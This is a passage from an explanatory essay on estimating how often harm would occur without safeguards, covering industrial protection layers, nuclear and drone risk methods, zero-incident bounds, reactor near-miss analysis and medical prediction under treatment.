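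The source of a failure probability also matters. Denney and Pai define a barrier's integrity as the probability that it does its job in a specified operating context and scenario, so a probability measured on dry runways in daylight wouldn't automatically apply to wet runways at dusk. For their self-taxiing aircraft, they propose counting how often the system fails to disengage its neural network when it should, over a given number of taxi operations. That count is a good way to detect a barrier getting worse. To convert it into a failure probability for the correction, an analyst would also need to know how many times disengagement was needed, because most taxi operations presumably never require it.

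### Estimating the demands directly

Engineers usually first estimate the rate without safeguards, which is how often trouble starts. They then multiply it by the probability that the safeguards fail to get the rate with safeguards. This avoids working back from the recorded rate, which would mean dividing by that small and uncertain probability.

The common method in the process industry is layer of protection analysis. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, describes its simplest form. The analyst estimates the frequency of an initiating event, multiplies it by the failure probability of each layer of protection, and compares the result with the frequency the company will tolerate. If the result is too high, the gap shows how reliable an additional safeguard has to be.

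For a hypothetical site with 0.05 demands per site-year, the cut-off and the human check would reduce the frequency to 0.001. If the company tolerates at most 0.0001, it needs a third safeguard that fails on no more than one demand in ten. The correction formula inverts this calculation and adds the recording probability, which a forward calculation doesn't need.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent of one another and of the initiating event. Jahanian notes that this rule greatly simplifies the calculation but isn't always easy to satisfy. If both safeguards at the site really failed on 5% of demands, the frequency with two safeguards would be 0.0025, and the third would reduce it to 0.00025 at best, more than twice what the company tolerates.

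When layers do depend on each other, analysts can draw a fault tree. This starts from one unwanted event and traces back the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, so a single failure, such as a loss of power, can appear under several safeguards at once. An event tree runs the other way, with these steps:

1. Start from one event, such as a fire in a road tunnel, and estimate its frequency.
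2. Draw two branches for each safeguard that should respond, one for success and one for failure.
3. Multiply the starting frequency by the probabilities along each path, which gives the frequency of the outcome at its end.

An event tree can distinguish a small fire from a disaster, whereas layer of protection analysis produces a single frequency. But event trees also usually assume that safeguards fail independently. In a tunnel, fire suppression and smoke extraction might share a power supply. Suppose the power is out 1% of the time, and the separate equipment for each system is out of order 1% of the time. Each system fails about 2% of the time, and multiplying those rates gives a failure of both in about one in 2,500 fires, but because they share the supply, both actually fail in about one in 100.

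Jahanian deals with this by dividing a tunnel's protection into independent parts, such as the power supply, and listing every combination of working and broken parts. Ten parts give 1,024 combinations. For each one, the analyst works out which tasks would succeed and how bad the fire would then be. This accounts for shared parts that the analyst knows about, but not for a shared weakness that nobody has noticed.

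Nuclear analysts at the U.S. Department of Energy evaluate each accident first without controls and then with them, and they have more detailed rules about what counts as unprotected. Under their standard, DOE-STD-3009-2014, they assume the largest quantities of hazardous material that the facility would hold. They compare the unprotected consequences with fixed thresholds. For the public, an estimated radiation dose above 25 rem calls for controls of the highest safety class. When they repeat the analysis with the chosen controls, they combine the likelihood of the initiating event with the probability that the preventive controls fail.

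In the unmitigated analysis, analysts may not count on fire suppression, ventilation filters, staff intervention, or programmes such as limits on flammable material. They may count on some passive features that would survive the accident. For example, they can assume that a dropped container stays closed if the fall is too short to break it. They can also assume limits on the amount of radioactive material present, because without them there would be no definite accident to analyse.

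Analysts generally take the likelihood of the unprotected accident to be the likelihood of the initiating event. If an earthquake could start a fire, they give the fire the same likelihood as the earthquake, even though many earthquakes wouldn't start one. If human error could cause the accident, they normally assume that it will happen more than once in a hundred years, unless they can justify a lower figure. These assumptions are deliberately cautious, which suits decisions about which controls to install, but the resulting likelihoods are probably too high to serve as best estimates.

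Drone regulators use a similar method with a points system. JARUS (2024), an international group of aviation authorities, publishes the Specific Operations Risk Assessment for flights that need individual approval. For the risk to people on the ground, the steps are these:

1. Find the drone's intrinsic risk class from its size, its maximum speed and the density of people below, with no credit for mitigations.
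2. Subtract points for mitigations, such as flying where most people are indoors or reducing the force of an impact.
3. Combine the final class with a separate class for the risk of hitting other aircraft. The result determines how reliably the operator has to keep control of the drone.

A drone three metres across with a top speed of 35 metres per second, flying over an area with between 500 and 5,000 people per square kilometre, starts in class 6. Shelter and a softer impact each take off one point, which brings it down to class 4. Each point corresponds to a reduction in risk of about 90%, so the two mitigations together count as roughly a hundredfold reduction.

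JARUS also limits the credit given for a mitigation. Measures that reduce the number of people at risk can't bring a drone below the class for an area from which the operator has excluded the public, because that area already has the fewest people to hit. Credit also depends on both how effective the mitigation is and how well evidence supports it, so a highly effective mitigation counts as weak if the operator merely declares that it works. This is a sensible response to the 40-fold uncertainty in the invented case, because operators must produce evidence before relying on a low failure probability.

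Ground risk can also be calculated as a simple product, as *Model functionality* (2024) does with three probabilities: that a drone loses control and comes down, that it then hits someone, and that the impact kills them. The probability of hitting someone varies with the hour of the day because people move around. The model treats the three events as independent, which may be wrong in places. For example, if a crowd's phones interfered with a drone's radio link, drones would lose control more often where there were more people to hit.

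Direct estimates also need data, which may not exist. *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), a white paper from ARPAS-UK, a British drone trade association, reports a consensus among manufacturers and operators that the latest JARUS method relies on unrealistic assumptions about how often a drone flies out of control beyond its permitted area, and that these assumptions are not based on real data. These companies have to pay for containment measures, so they have an interest in a lower figure. But JARUS could answer the complaint by publishing the flight data behind its assumptions, if it has any.

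When direct estimates do have data, it often comes from operations with safeguards. The Department of Energy's standard allows analysts to use highway accident rates to justify classing a vehicle crash followed by a fire as unlikely. Those rates come from roads with speed limits and from vehicles with brakes and well-protected fuel tanks. They are reasonable for a truck inside a nuclear site, where most of those safeguards remain, but not for a vehicle without them. Similarly, JARUS doesn't let operators who apply to fly drones in riskier places automatically take credit for the safety record of the many small drones already flying under simpler rules.

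Direct estimates can also be too low, as at the collider in 2008, when the helium leak exceeded the supposed maximum. Both calculations are therefore worth making when the data allow it. The invented sites could program the cut-off to log each time it stopped the process. Over 10,000 site-years, the log would have about 450 entries if the safeguards failed independently, and about 180 if their failures overlapped as in the table. Analysts could use the log and the ten estimated incidents to work out how much the failures overlap, which they could not do from the incident record or from separate tests of the two safeguards.

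### Where the correction misleads

The formula adds back only the demands that a safeguard stopped after they had begun. Other safeguards prevent demands from arising. A fence keeps out trespassers who would have damaged the equipment, and a well-trained operator keeps the process from drifting towards its limits. The episodes they prevent appear in neither the incident record nor the cut-off's log, because they never begin. Suppose training at the invented sites prevents four out of five episodes of trouble. The corrected rate of 0.05 per site-year is then the rate without the cut-off and the human check, but with trained staff. Without training as well, the rate would be 0.25.

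A drone operator who flies only at quiet hours encounters fewer other aircraft, which lowers the risk of collision and leaves fewer near misses to count. Measuring the benefit would require comparing operations with and without the restriction. The Department of Energy's analysts partly avoid this problem because, by default, they give training no credit for reducing human error unless they can justify it.

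Safeguards can also increase the number of demands. Operators who trust the cut-off may run the process faster and closer to its limits, as a driver with good brakes may follow the car in front more closely. Suppose that three-fifths of the demands at the invented sites happen only because the operators rely on the cut-off. If the company removed both safeguards and told everyone, the operators would presumably slow down, and the rate of harm would be 0.02 per site-year instead of 0.05.

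The unmitigated rate of 0.05 assumes the same activity, so it is correct for a process that people run just as hard without safeguards. It is also the right forecast if the safeguards fail without anyone noticing, as with the stuck valve that MIRI's engineer describes, because people who think they are protected don't become more careful. It is too high a forecast after an announced removal of the safeguards. In medicine, researchers with data on individual patients can sometimes adjust for differences of this kind, but an incident record rarely contains enough detail to do so.

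Another error is to count the same safeguard twice. Suppose the cut-off's failure rate of one in ten came from a trial in which staff were also watching, and the testers counted a failure only when neither the cut-off nor the staff stopped the demand. That figure already includes the staff's check. If the recorded rate is 0.001, the unmitigated rate is 0.01, but an analyst who also multiplied the one in ten by the staff's failure rate of one in five would get 0.05. Staff are also counted twice if they log trouble as a demand only after their first attempt to fix it has failed, and the analyst then corrects for those attempts.

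The drone method shows how easily a figure meant to exclude safeguards can include one. Its table of intrinsic ground risk used to give credit for keeping the drone within the pilot's sight, so the starting figure for such flights already included some protection. JARUS moved that credit to the list of mitigations when it revised the method. For collisions with other aircraft, the pilot's sight is still credited at two stages. It lowers the initial risk class, because the crew can see traffic and stay away from it, and it satisfies the requirement for a way to avoid aircraft that come close. Both benefits may be real, but they depend on the same pilot's sight and would fail together in haze, so multiplying them as if they were independent would overstate the protection.

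The last mistake is to correct for safeguards that the new hazard will also face. Suppose the invented sites adopt a raw material that causes trouble as often as the old one, and that the cut-off senses equally well. The cut-off and the human check will still be there, so the ratio of failure probabilities is 1, and the expected rate is the old mitigated rate of 0.001 incidents per site-year. The recorded rate needs only to be doubled, to account for unrecorded incidents. Multiplying it by 100 to remove the effect of the safeguards would give 0.05. Even if the cut-off misses the new material twice as often, and the two safeguards fail independently, the expected rate rises only to 0.002, which is 25 times lower than 0.05.

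## Records with no accidents, and what near misses add

Suppose the invented sites had recorded no harmful events in their 10,000 site-years. The correction formula would give a rate of zero, but the process could still be harmful. If the true rate were one recorded event per 10,000 site-years, the record would still be empty more than a third of the time. An empty record can only rule out high rates, because a dangerous enough process would probably have caused a recorded incident in that time.

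### The rule of three

Assume that incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, *r*. Divide the exposure, *T*, into *n* short intervals, so that the chance of an incident in each is about *rT/n*. The chance that every interval passes without one is (1 − *rT/n*)^*n*, which approaches e^(−*rT*) as the intervals get shorter. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3 ÷ T*

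Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the invented sites, it gives an upper bound on the recorded rate of 3 in 10,000 site-years. At any higher rate, a record with no incidents would occur less than one time in twenty. One recorded incident would raise the bound only to about 4.7 in 10,000, so the difference between none and one is smaller than people tend to feel.

An analyst can bound the unmitigated rate by dividing the bound on the recorded rate by the same probabilities as before. If the safeguards fail together on 2% of demands and staff record every incident, the bound is 1.5 per 100 site-years. If half of incidents go unrecorded, it is 3 per 100. At that second rate, 10,000 site-years would bring 300 demands and about six incidents. Staff would record three of them on average, and the record would be empty 5% of the time. So 10,000 site-years without a recorded incident are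 compatible with a process that, without its safeguards, would do harm at each site about every 33 years.

Better safeguards raise this bound, because they could have prevented more accidents. If the safeguards might fail on as few as 0.5% of demands, the low end of the range considered earlier, the bound rises from 3 in 100 to 12 in 100. An analyst who wants a safe upper bound therefore has to assume the lowest plausible failure rate for the safeguards.

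Tighter bounds also need a lot of exposure. Showing that the recorded rate is below one in a million site-years would take three million site-years without an incident. The same arithmetic limits what a developer can conclude from an AI system that has so far run without an incident.

### Adding a prior

People often need a best guess as well as a bound. A Bayesian analyst describes what they believed about the rate before seeing the record as a probability distribution, called a prior, and then updates it with the record. The usual prior for a rate is a gamma distribution, whose two parameters, *a* and *b*, act like *a* imaginary events in *b* imaginary site-years of exposure.

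The prior gives each rate *r* a weight proportional to *r*^(*a*−1) × e^(−*br*). The chance of seeing *k* events in exposure *T* is proportional to *r*^*k* × e^(−*rT*). Multiplying them gives another gamma distribution, with *a* + *k* events in *b* + *T* site-years, and its average is the new estimate:

*estimated rate = (a + k) ÷ (b + T)*

With no events, *k* is zero, so the numerator comes entirely from the prior. Here are the results for four priors with the same empty record.

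| Prior | *a* | *b* (site-years) | Estimate per 10,000 site-years | 95% upper limit per 10,000 site-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally plausible | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Half an event, no exposure | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Similar sites had 5 events in 10,000 site-years | 5 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| A safety study that predicts 1 event in a million site-years | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

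The top row reproduces the rule of three. With it, the analyst can also say there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, which the rule alone doesn't justify. But this holds only if the analyst believed beforehand that a thousand events a year was as plausible as one a century. The half-event prior corresponds to the assumption Freitas-Groff used for inventions that had never caused an extinction.

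The four estimates differ by a factor of about 250. With the same correction for safeguards and unrecorded incidents as above, they imply between one harmful event per unprotected site every 40 years and one every 10,000 years. Ten times as many accident-free site-years would reduce the gap only to a factor of 50. The record affects the estimate most when the analyst starts out knowing little. Someone who trusts the safety study learns almost nothing from 10,000 accident-free site-years, so the debate should be about whether the study is reliable.

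### A bound is not an estimate

Physicists once used a very long accident-free record to argue that an experiment was safe. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn ordinary matter into more strangelets until it had consumed the Earth. If this were possible, cosmic rays should have made such particles too, and some would have destroyed the Moon. Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years to set an upper bound on the risk, and Dar and colleagues used the rate at which stars explode.

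The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objects to how both groups described their results. Dar and colleagues' main bound on the risk of catastrophe was 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years. They said this meant the collider could safely run for 500 million years. But that is 50 million ten-year runs, and at the bound the expected number of catastrophes over that time would be one, so the bound was consistent with the Earth probably being destroyed.

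It was also consistent with no risk at all, which is what current theory implies. The physicists hadn't seen something they would have expected to see if the risk were above a certain value. As Kent stresses, this doesn't show where below that value the risk lies.

Even these bounds required assumptions about how collisions would create strangelets, how fast the strangelets would move, how they would interact with atomic nuclei and how stable they would be. Busza and colleagues' revised bounds, all based only on the Moon's survival, range from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, a 500,000-fold difference that depends on the assumptions used. Neither group put a number on how confident it was in its assumptions, and Kent doubts that the bounds mean much without one. The bound for the invented sites has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it holds only if the rate was steady, the exposure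 was of the right kind and somebody would have noticed an incident.

Kent proposes that anyone given only an upper bound on a risk should ask whether they would go ahead if they knew the risk was equal to that bound. With six billion people alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million means 120 expected deaths, and the weakest bound from the Moon allows 60,000. He argues that nobody would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, so the bound alone wasn't reassuring enough.

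Alvaro de Rujula, who led the panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent uses the product only to judge whether the bound suffices without other evidence. It would be absurd as a forecast, since the true risk may well be zero. After Kent criticised their reassuring remarks about the bounds, Busza and colleagues removed the remarks and said that the theoretical arguments were compelling on their own. Kent doesn't dispute those arguments in his paper, but he warns that they aren't independent of the bounds, because an error in the theory could also undermine the calculation about the Moon.

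The opposite mistake is to give an estimate without any analysis to support it. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million, and that the calculations gave a slightly lower figure. Kent points out that the scientists' analysis contained no such probability, nor anything from which to derive one. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the figure up.

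A regulator of the invented sites who wouldn't accept an unmitigated rate of 3 in 100 can't rely on the empty record alone. An insurer who set the sites' premiums as though 3 in 100 were the expected rate would probably charge far too much. Both need evidence about incidents that stopped short of harm.

### Giving a near miss a probability

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has collected such evidence since 1979. It began its Accident Sequence Precursor Program shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station damaged a reactor's core. A precursor is an event that could have led to core damage if other things had also gone wrong. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the analysis works roughly like this:

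1. Power stations have to report certain failures and unusual events. Screeners discard about 85% of the reports as unimportant.
2. For events that need a detailed analysis, an analyst takes a computer model of the plant, made up of event trees and fault trees, and changes it to match what happened. If the plant lost its outside power supply, for example, the analyst treats that loss as certain.
3. The analyst uses the model to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too, allowing for repairs that the crew could have made.

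The result is the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong. If equipment was broken but no event required it, the analyst instead calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand.

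In March 1975, an engineer at the Browns Ferry station in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to look for air leaks around a wall seal. The fire burned through cables that controlled two reactors. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling and the instruments that monitored its core's power. The operators shut it down by hand and cooled it by opening relief valves remotely and using pumps intended for other jobs. The core survived, so a count of core damage accidents would not include the event. The NRC gives it a conditional core damage probability of 0.4. It gives 0.006 to the combination of the leaking, corroded reactor lid that inspectors found at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002 and other faults there.

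### Why add up the probabilities

Adding up the conditional probabilities of harm for each near miss gives a rough estimate of how many accidents such events would cause on average. Suppose the invented sites had no harmful events but logged five occasions when the cut-off failed and staff stopped the process in time. If the human check fails one time in five, each occasion had a one in five chance of ending in harm. These chances sum to 1, so the estimated mitigated rate is about 1 per 10,000 site-years, whereas the empty record alone gave only an upper bound.

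The log also helps show whether the safeguards fail together. If the check failed half the time once the cut-off had failed, as in the earlier example of overlapping failures, the sum would be 2.5. But staff would then have had only a 3% chance of catching all five, so the log is evidence against an overlap that strong.

For reactors, the results changed quickly enough to be useful. Analysts found 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 and estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, according to Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004), published in the National Academy of Engineering volume *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*. They found another 58 in 1980 and 1981, so precursors hadn't become rare, but these were less dangerous. The estimated rate fell to 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years, about a fourteenth of the earlier figure. Sattison attributes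 the fall to more reliable systems, extra protection and fewer linked failures.

Nobody could have found this out by counting accidents over two years. By the rule of three, it would take almost 19,000 reactor-years without core damage to show that the rate is below 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years, which is about 190 years for a fleet of 100 reactors.

Adding probabilities is also better than counting the near misses. The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk, so on average each carried almost 70 times as much risk as each of the other 72. A station manager could therefore reduce the number of precursors by fixing minor faults and still leave most of the risk in place.

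### What the models leave out

The probabilities come from models that have changed a great deal. The earliest had standard event trees for only four kinds of initiating event and hardly distinguished one plant from another. By 1994, the NRC had 75 models for individual plants. Sattison says it would be wrong to read overall risk trends from the programme's reports because the models and the rules for selecting events kept changing. The comparison between the 1970s and 1980–81 is fairer than most because analysts used the same process for both periods. But he calls those early models less than adequate, so the direction of the fall is more believable than its size.

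To check its results, the NRC tests how much uncertain assumptions change them, has a second analyst review the work, and gives the plant 30 days to comment on a precursor. These checks can catch a wrong number or a misunderstanding of how the plant works, but they are less likely to reveal an assumption that everyone involved shares.

Some events don't fit into the models. In 1990, analysts identified 28 precursors but set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or lacked enough information. Those 53 events added nothing to the sum, so the total for that year may be much too low. By 1997 the number set aside had fallen to zero. But in 2024 most plant models still didn't include internal fires, internal floods, or both, even though the Browns Ferry accident was a fire. For those hazards, analysts use the plant's own studies to make a rougher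 judgement.

An accident sequence that nobody has imagined is a harder problem, because no event tree contains it and so it has no probability in the model. Sattison replies that when analysts can't place a noteworthy event in a model, the model may be inadequate. The screening rules help analysts catch such events, because reviewers can keep any event that they judge from experience could have led to core damage. This is a good reply when part of the sequence happens first and somebody recognises it, but it doesn't help when the first visible step is the accident.

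The method also depends on people reporting near misses. Sattison describes compliance in the nuclear industry as "virtually absolute", because federal inspectors work at every station and the penalties are severe. Few other industries share these conditions. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes how Peter Madsen studied two decades of uncrewed NASA flights and found that people were less likely to report near misses when the organisation's safety climate was poor. A fall in reported near misses could therefore mean that an organisation has become safer or that its staff have become less willing to report them.

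### Warning or proof of safety?

People who know about a near miss may still draw the wrong lesson from it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* with students and with NASA employees and contractors. They count an event as a near miss only if chance helped to avert failure.

In their first study, participants rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They gave the manager similar ratings after a near miss and a success but significantly different ratings after a failure, even though luck had separated the near miss from the failure.

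The second set of studies examined the decisions people make after learning about near misses. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on the chance of failure, and gave one group a paragraph about earlier near misses as well. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option, even though the paragraph gave them a reason to think that things had nearly gone wrong.

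This could be sensible if surviving a near miss is evidence that the danger is smaller than people thought. Dillon and Tinsley considered that explanation, but their analysis suggests that participants felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

Suppose a manager of the invented sites expects the cut-off to fail once in 1,000 site-years, and gives this prior the same weight as observing one failure in 1,000 site-years. The manager also thinks the human check fails one time in five, based on two failures in ten trials. The expected rate of harm is then 2 per 10,000 site-years. In the next 100 site-years, the cut-off fails once and staff catch the problem. The check has now failed twice in eleven trials, so its estimated failure probability falls from 20% to 18%, but the estimated rate of cut-off failures rises from 1 to 1.8 per 1,000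 site-years. The expected rate of harm therefore rises by about two-thirds, to 3.3 per 10,000 site-years. Updating only on the staff's success would have lowered the estimate.

A near miss can also lower the estimated risk. If the manager already knew how often the cut-off failed, the only new information would be that the check had worked again, so the estimate should fall slightly. This applies only when a safeguard stopped the harm. If the town was spared because the wind happened to be blowing away from it, the near miss is no evidence that the safeguards work.

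How people interpret a near miss also seems to matter. In a follow-up paper, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people underestimate later danger and take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. An article by near-miss researchers on PreventionWeb gives the example of a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city. Residents can take it as evidence that hurricanes are a serious threat or that the warnings don't matter, and the weather records would be the same either way.

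## Medicine: estimating untreated risk from treated patients

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, needs to know how likely the patient is to have a heart attack without it. This is an unmitigated rate for one person, with the statin as the safeguard. British doctors use a calculator called QRISK and generally consider a statin if the patient's estimated chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years is above 10%. Researchers build such calculators, known as clinical prediction models, from the records of past patients. Many of those patients took protective drugs and had fewer heart attacks as a result, so a model fitted to their records predicts too low a risk for someone who takes nothing.

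Medicine has the most developed methods for correcting this error, partly because the error can lead doctors to withhold treatment from people who need it. Medicine also has better data than an accident log provides, because medical records include patients who stayed well and often show who received treatment, when it began and how ill each patient was. Doctors leave some patients untreated, so researchers can see some outcomes without the safeguard.

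### Treatment that starts after the prediction

Researchers can easily account for a drug that a patient already takes on the day of the prediction by including it in the model alongside age and blood pressure. Accounting for a drug that the patient starts later is harder. In *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, Pajouheshnia, Damen and colleagues (2017) use the term *treatment drop-in* for cases where a patient starts the treatment that the model is supposed to help doctors decide on after researchers have measured the risk factors but before they record the outcome. The model can't include drop-in as a risk factor because nobody knows at the start which patients will begin treatment later.

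Drop-in can be large. In one study that Pajouheshnia and colleagues cite, the share of people taking statins rose from 9.7% to 63.7% over ten years. Records from the first day alone would miss most of the people who were taking statins by the end.

Their review covered 302 articles, published up to June 2013, that developed or tested models of cardiovascular risk in the general population. Ninety-one didn't mention treatment, and 79 left treated patients out of the analysis. Only three reported how medication changed during the study, and none of the 124 articles that developed a new model allowed for such changes. Reporting had improved by the end of the period, but three important calculators released later, including QRISK3, don't account for drop-in either.

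Not every treatment needs a correction. If a model will help decide who gets a kidney transplant, researchers should correct for transplants, but they can leave in the effect of dialysis, because future patients will have it too. A model built on data from a country where everyone gets dialysis would still underestimate the risk in a place without it. Anyone estimating an unmitigated rate makes the same choice when they specify which safeguards to treat as absent.

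Drop-in also makes an accurate model look inaccurate. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 20% of a group would have a heart attack without statins. Doctors then give the group statins, and only 12% have one. The model seems to overestimate the risk, but lowering its predictions to match would make it worse at identifying who needs statins. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes how to avoid this by estimating when each treated patient would have had a heart attack without the drug and testing the model against those dates. The accuracy of this test depends on how accurately the drug's effect is estimated.

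### Four kinds of risk

"The patient's risk" can mean several things, even with only one disease and one possible treatment. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) defines four target quantities and illustrates them with 2,045 Dutch patients who had started dialysis for kidney failure. During the study, 749 patients received a transplant and 1,470 died, 248 of them after a transplant. The ten-year figures for a 50-year-old follow.

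| Target quantity | What it counts | Ten-year figure | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under current treatment practice | Death, with or without a transplant | 43% | Telling patients what to expect from current care |
| Risk while untreated | Death before any transplant | 34% | Managing a waiting list for a scarce treatment |
| Risk of the event or treatment | Death or a transplant, whichever comes first | 95% | Planning how long patients will stay on dialysis |
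| Hypothetical risk without treatment | Death if nobody could have a transplant | 59–62% | Deciding whether to start treatment |

The second and fourth rows are easy to confuse because both seem to describe patients without a transplant. But the 34% counts only deaths before a transplant. A patient who gets a new kidney in the second year can't add to it, even if they would soon have died on dialysis. To calculate the hypothetical risk, researchers have to estimate what would have happened to that patient over the remaining eight years without the transplant.

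Only the hypothetical risk can guide the decision to treat. The other three are correct for new patients only while doctors keep treating the same kinds of people at the same pace. If doctors saw the 43% and concluded that 50-year-olds didn't need transplants, they would stop the transplants that had kept the figure that low. Researchers call this the prediction paradox.

The hypothetical risk is also the hardest to estimate, since nobody observed a world without transplants. Van Geloven and colleagues estimated it in four ways, with results from 59% to 62%. This close agreement offers limited reassurance, because all four methods relied on at most the same five recorded patient characteristics. If surgeons favoured patients who were healthier in ways not reflected in those characteristics, all four estimates would be too high.

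Researchers often recommend a risk estimate for decisions that require a different one. In *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues (2022) examined 33 papers from the early months of the pandemic with prediction models for Covid-19 patients. In 21 of them, the developers recommended their model for treatment decisions but hadn't estimated the risk without treatment. Twelve of those 21 never mentioned treatments that began after the prediction. In another four papers, the developers had counted treatment as part of the bad outcome, so a high score could just mean that doctors usually sent such patients to intensive care. Only five of the 33 papers clearly matched the analysis to the intended use.

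### Weighting the untreated patients

A common way to estimate the hypothetical risk is *inverse probability weighting*. Researchers let untreated patients stand in for similar patients who received treatment. The fewer untreated patients there are of a given kind, the more each one counts:

*weight of an untreated patient = 1 ÷ share of similar patients who went untreated*

In an invented example, half of 1,000 patients have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. Without treatment, 30% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones would die, so the true untreated risk is 20%. Treatment halves each patient's risk. Doctors treat 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones, which on average gives these results.

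| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated patients | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Deaths among them | 67.5 | 2.5 | 70 |
| Untreated patients | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Deaths among them | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Deaths if nobody had treatment | 150 | 50 | 200 |

An analyst who ignores treatment counts 130 deaths and estimates the risk at 13%. This is correct for current practice but well below the untreated risk of 20%.

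Dropping the treated patients removes the effect of treatment, but it makes the estimate of untreated risk slightly worse because it also removes most patients with the severe form. Doctors treated nearly everyone with that form, so nine in ten of the 500 untreated patients have the mild form. Of those 500, 60 die, or 12%. Comparing the two groups directly would make the treatment look harmful, since 14% of treated patients die.

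Weighting corrects for the shortage of severe patients in the untreated group. Only one in ten severe patients went untreated, so each of those counts as ten. Nine in ten mild patients went untreated, so each of those counts as about 1.11. The 15 deaths among untreated severe patients become 150, and the 45 among untreated mild patients become 50. That makes 200 deaths in 1,000 patients, which matches the true untreated risk of 20%.

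The analyst didn't need to know that treatment halves the risk, because weighting requires only that some people went untreated. Correcting a record with a known failure probability does require a figure for how well the safeguard works.

### What weighting needs

Weighting gives the right answer only if the analyst has a record of every reason for treatment that also affects the outcome. Suppose nobody had recorded how severe each case was. Half of all patients went untreated, so each untreated patient would count as two, and the 60 deaths among 500 patients would become 120 among 1,000. The estimate would again be 12%, the same as if the analyst had dropped the treated patients. The analyst couldn't detect this error from the data. Van Geloven and colleagues say that only the people who made the treatment decisions can confirm what they based those decisions on.

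Prosepe and colleagues had this problem with their own data on 22,251 Dutch hospital patients with Covid-19, using a different technique that depends on the same assumption. For a 75-year-old man with two other medical conditions, they estimated a 40% risk of death within 28 days under current practice and 39% if intensive care were unavailable. Taken literally, this would mean that the availability of intensive care slightly increased his risk of death. They attributed the result mostly to missing information, such as patients' breathing rates and blood oxygen levels, which doctors presumably considered when deciding whom to send to intensive care.

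The method also requires some untreated patients at every level of risk, preferably more than a handful. In the invented example, 15 deaths among the 50 untreated severe patients account for three-quarters of the final estimate. If ten or twenty of them had died by chance instead, the estimate would have been 15% or 25%. If doctors had treated 99% of the severe patients, only five would have gone untreated. Each would count as 100 patients, so a single extra death would raise the estimate by ten percentage points.

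If doctors treated every severe patient, there would be no untreated severe patients to weight. Any estimate of their untreated risk would then be "pure extrapolation" (*Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations*, 2025) and could be wrong by any amount. Researchers can sometimes avoid this by predicting risk over a shorter period. If every patient of a certain kind starts treatment within a year, researchers can still use the data to estimate their untreated risk for the first few months.

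*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains, in a general discussion of missing data, that without assumptions about who received treatment, the risk under a given treatment can only be placed within an interval. The interval's width is the share of people who did not receive that treatment, so for the risk without treatment, it is the share who were treated. In the invented example, 60 untreated patients died, and the 500 treated patients might all have lived or all have died without treatment, so the untreated risk is between 6% and 56%.

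If everyone receives treatment, the interval runs from 0 to 100%. Assuming that treatment never kills anyone raises the lower end to the observed death rate but leaves the upper end at 100%. The invented industrial sites are in this position because they all have both the cut-off and the human check. Weighting could help only if some sites had run without one of the safeguards and someone had recorded why.

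When every patient is treated, estimating the untreated risk requires outside information, such as a trial of the treatment. If trials show that the treatment halves the risk of death, and 15% of treated severe patients die, then about 30% would die without it.

Another source for estimating untreated risk is patients from before the treatment existed. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) gives an example from radiotherapy, where some cancer patients now receive proton beams instead of the older photon beams. Researchers fitted a model to earlier patients, all of whom received photons, and used it to predict outcomes for the proton patients had they received photons too. The model predicted that 47% would have had trouble swallowing, but only 25% did. The whole difference is due to protons only if nothing else that matters changed between the two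 periods. Any past frequency used as a base rate depends on the same assumption.

Finally, the estimate assumes that people would behave the same way without treatment as they do with it. Patients who knew that no treatment was available might live more carefully, just as operators might work more carefully after losing their cut-off.

### Results with real patients

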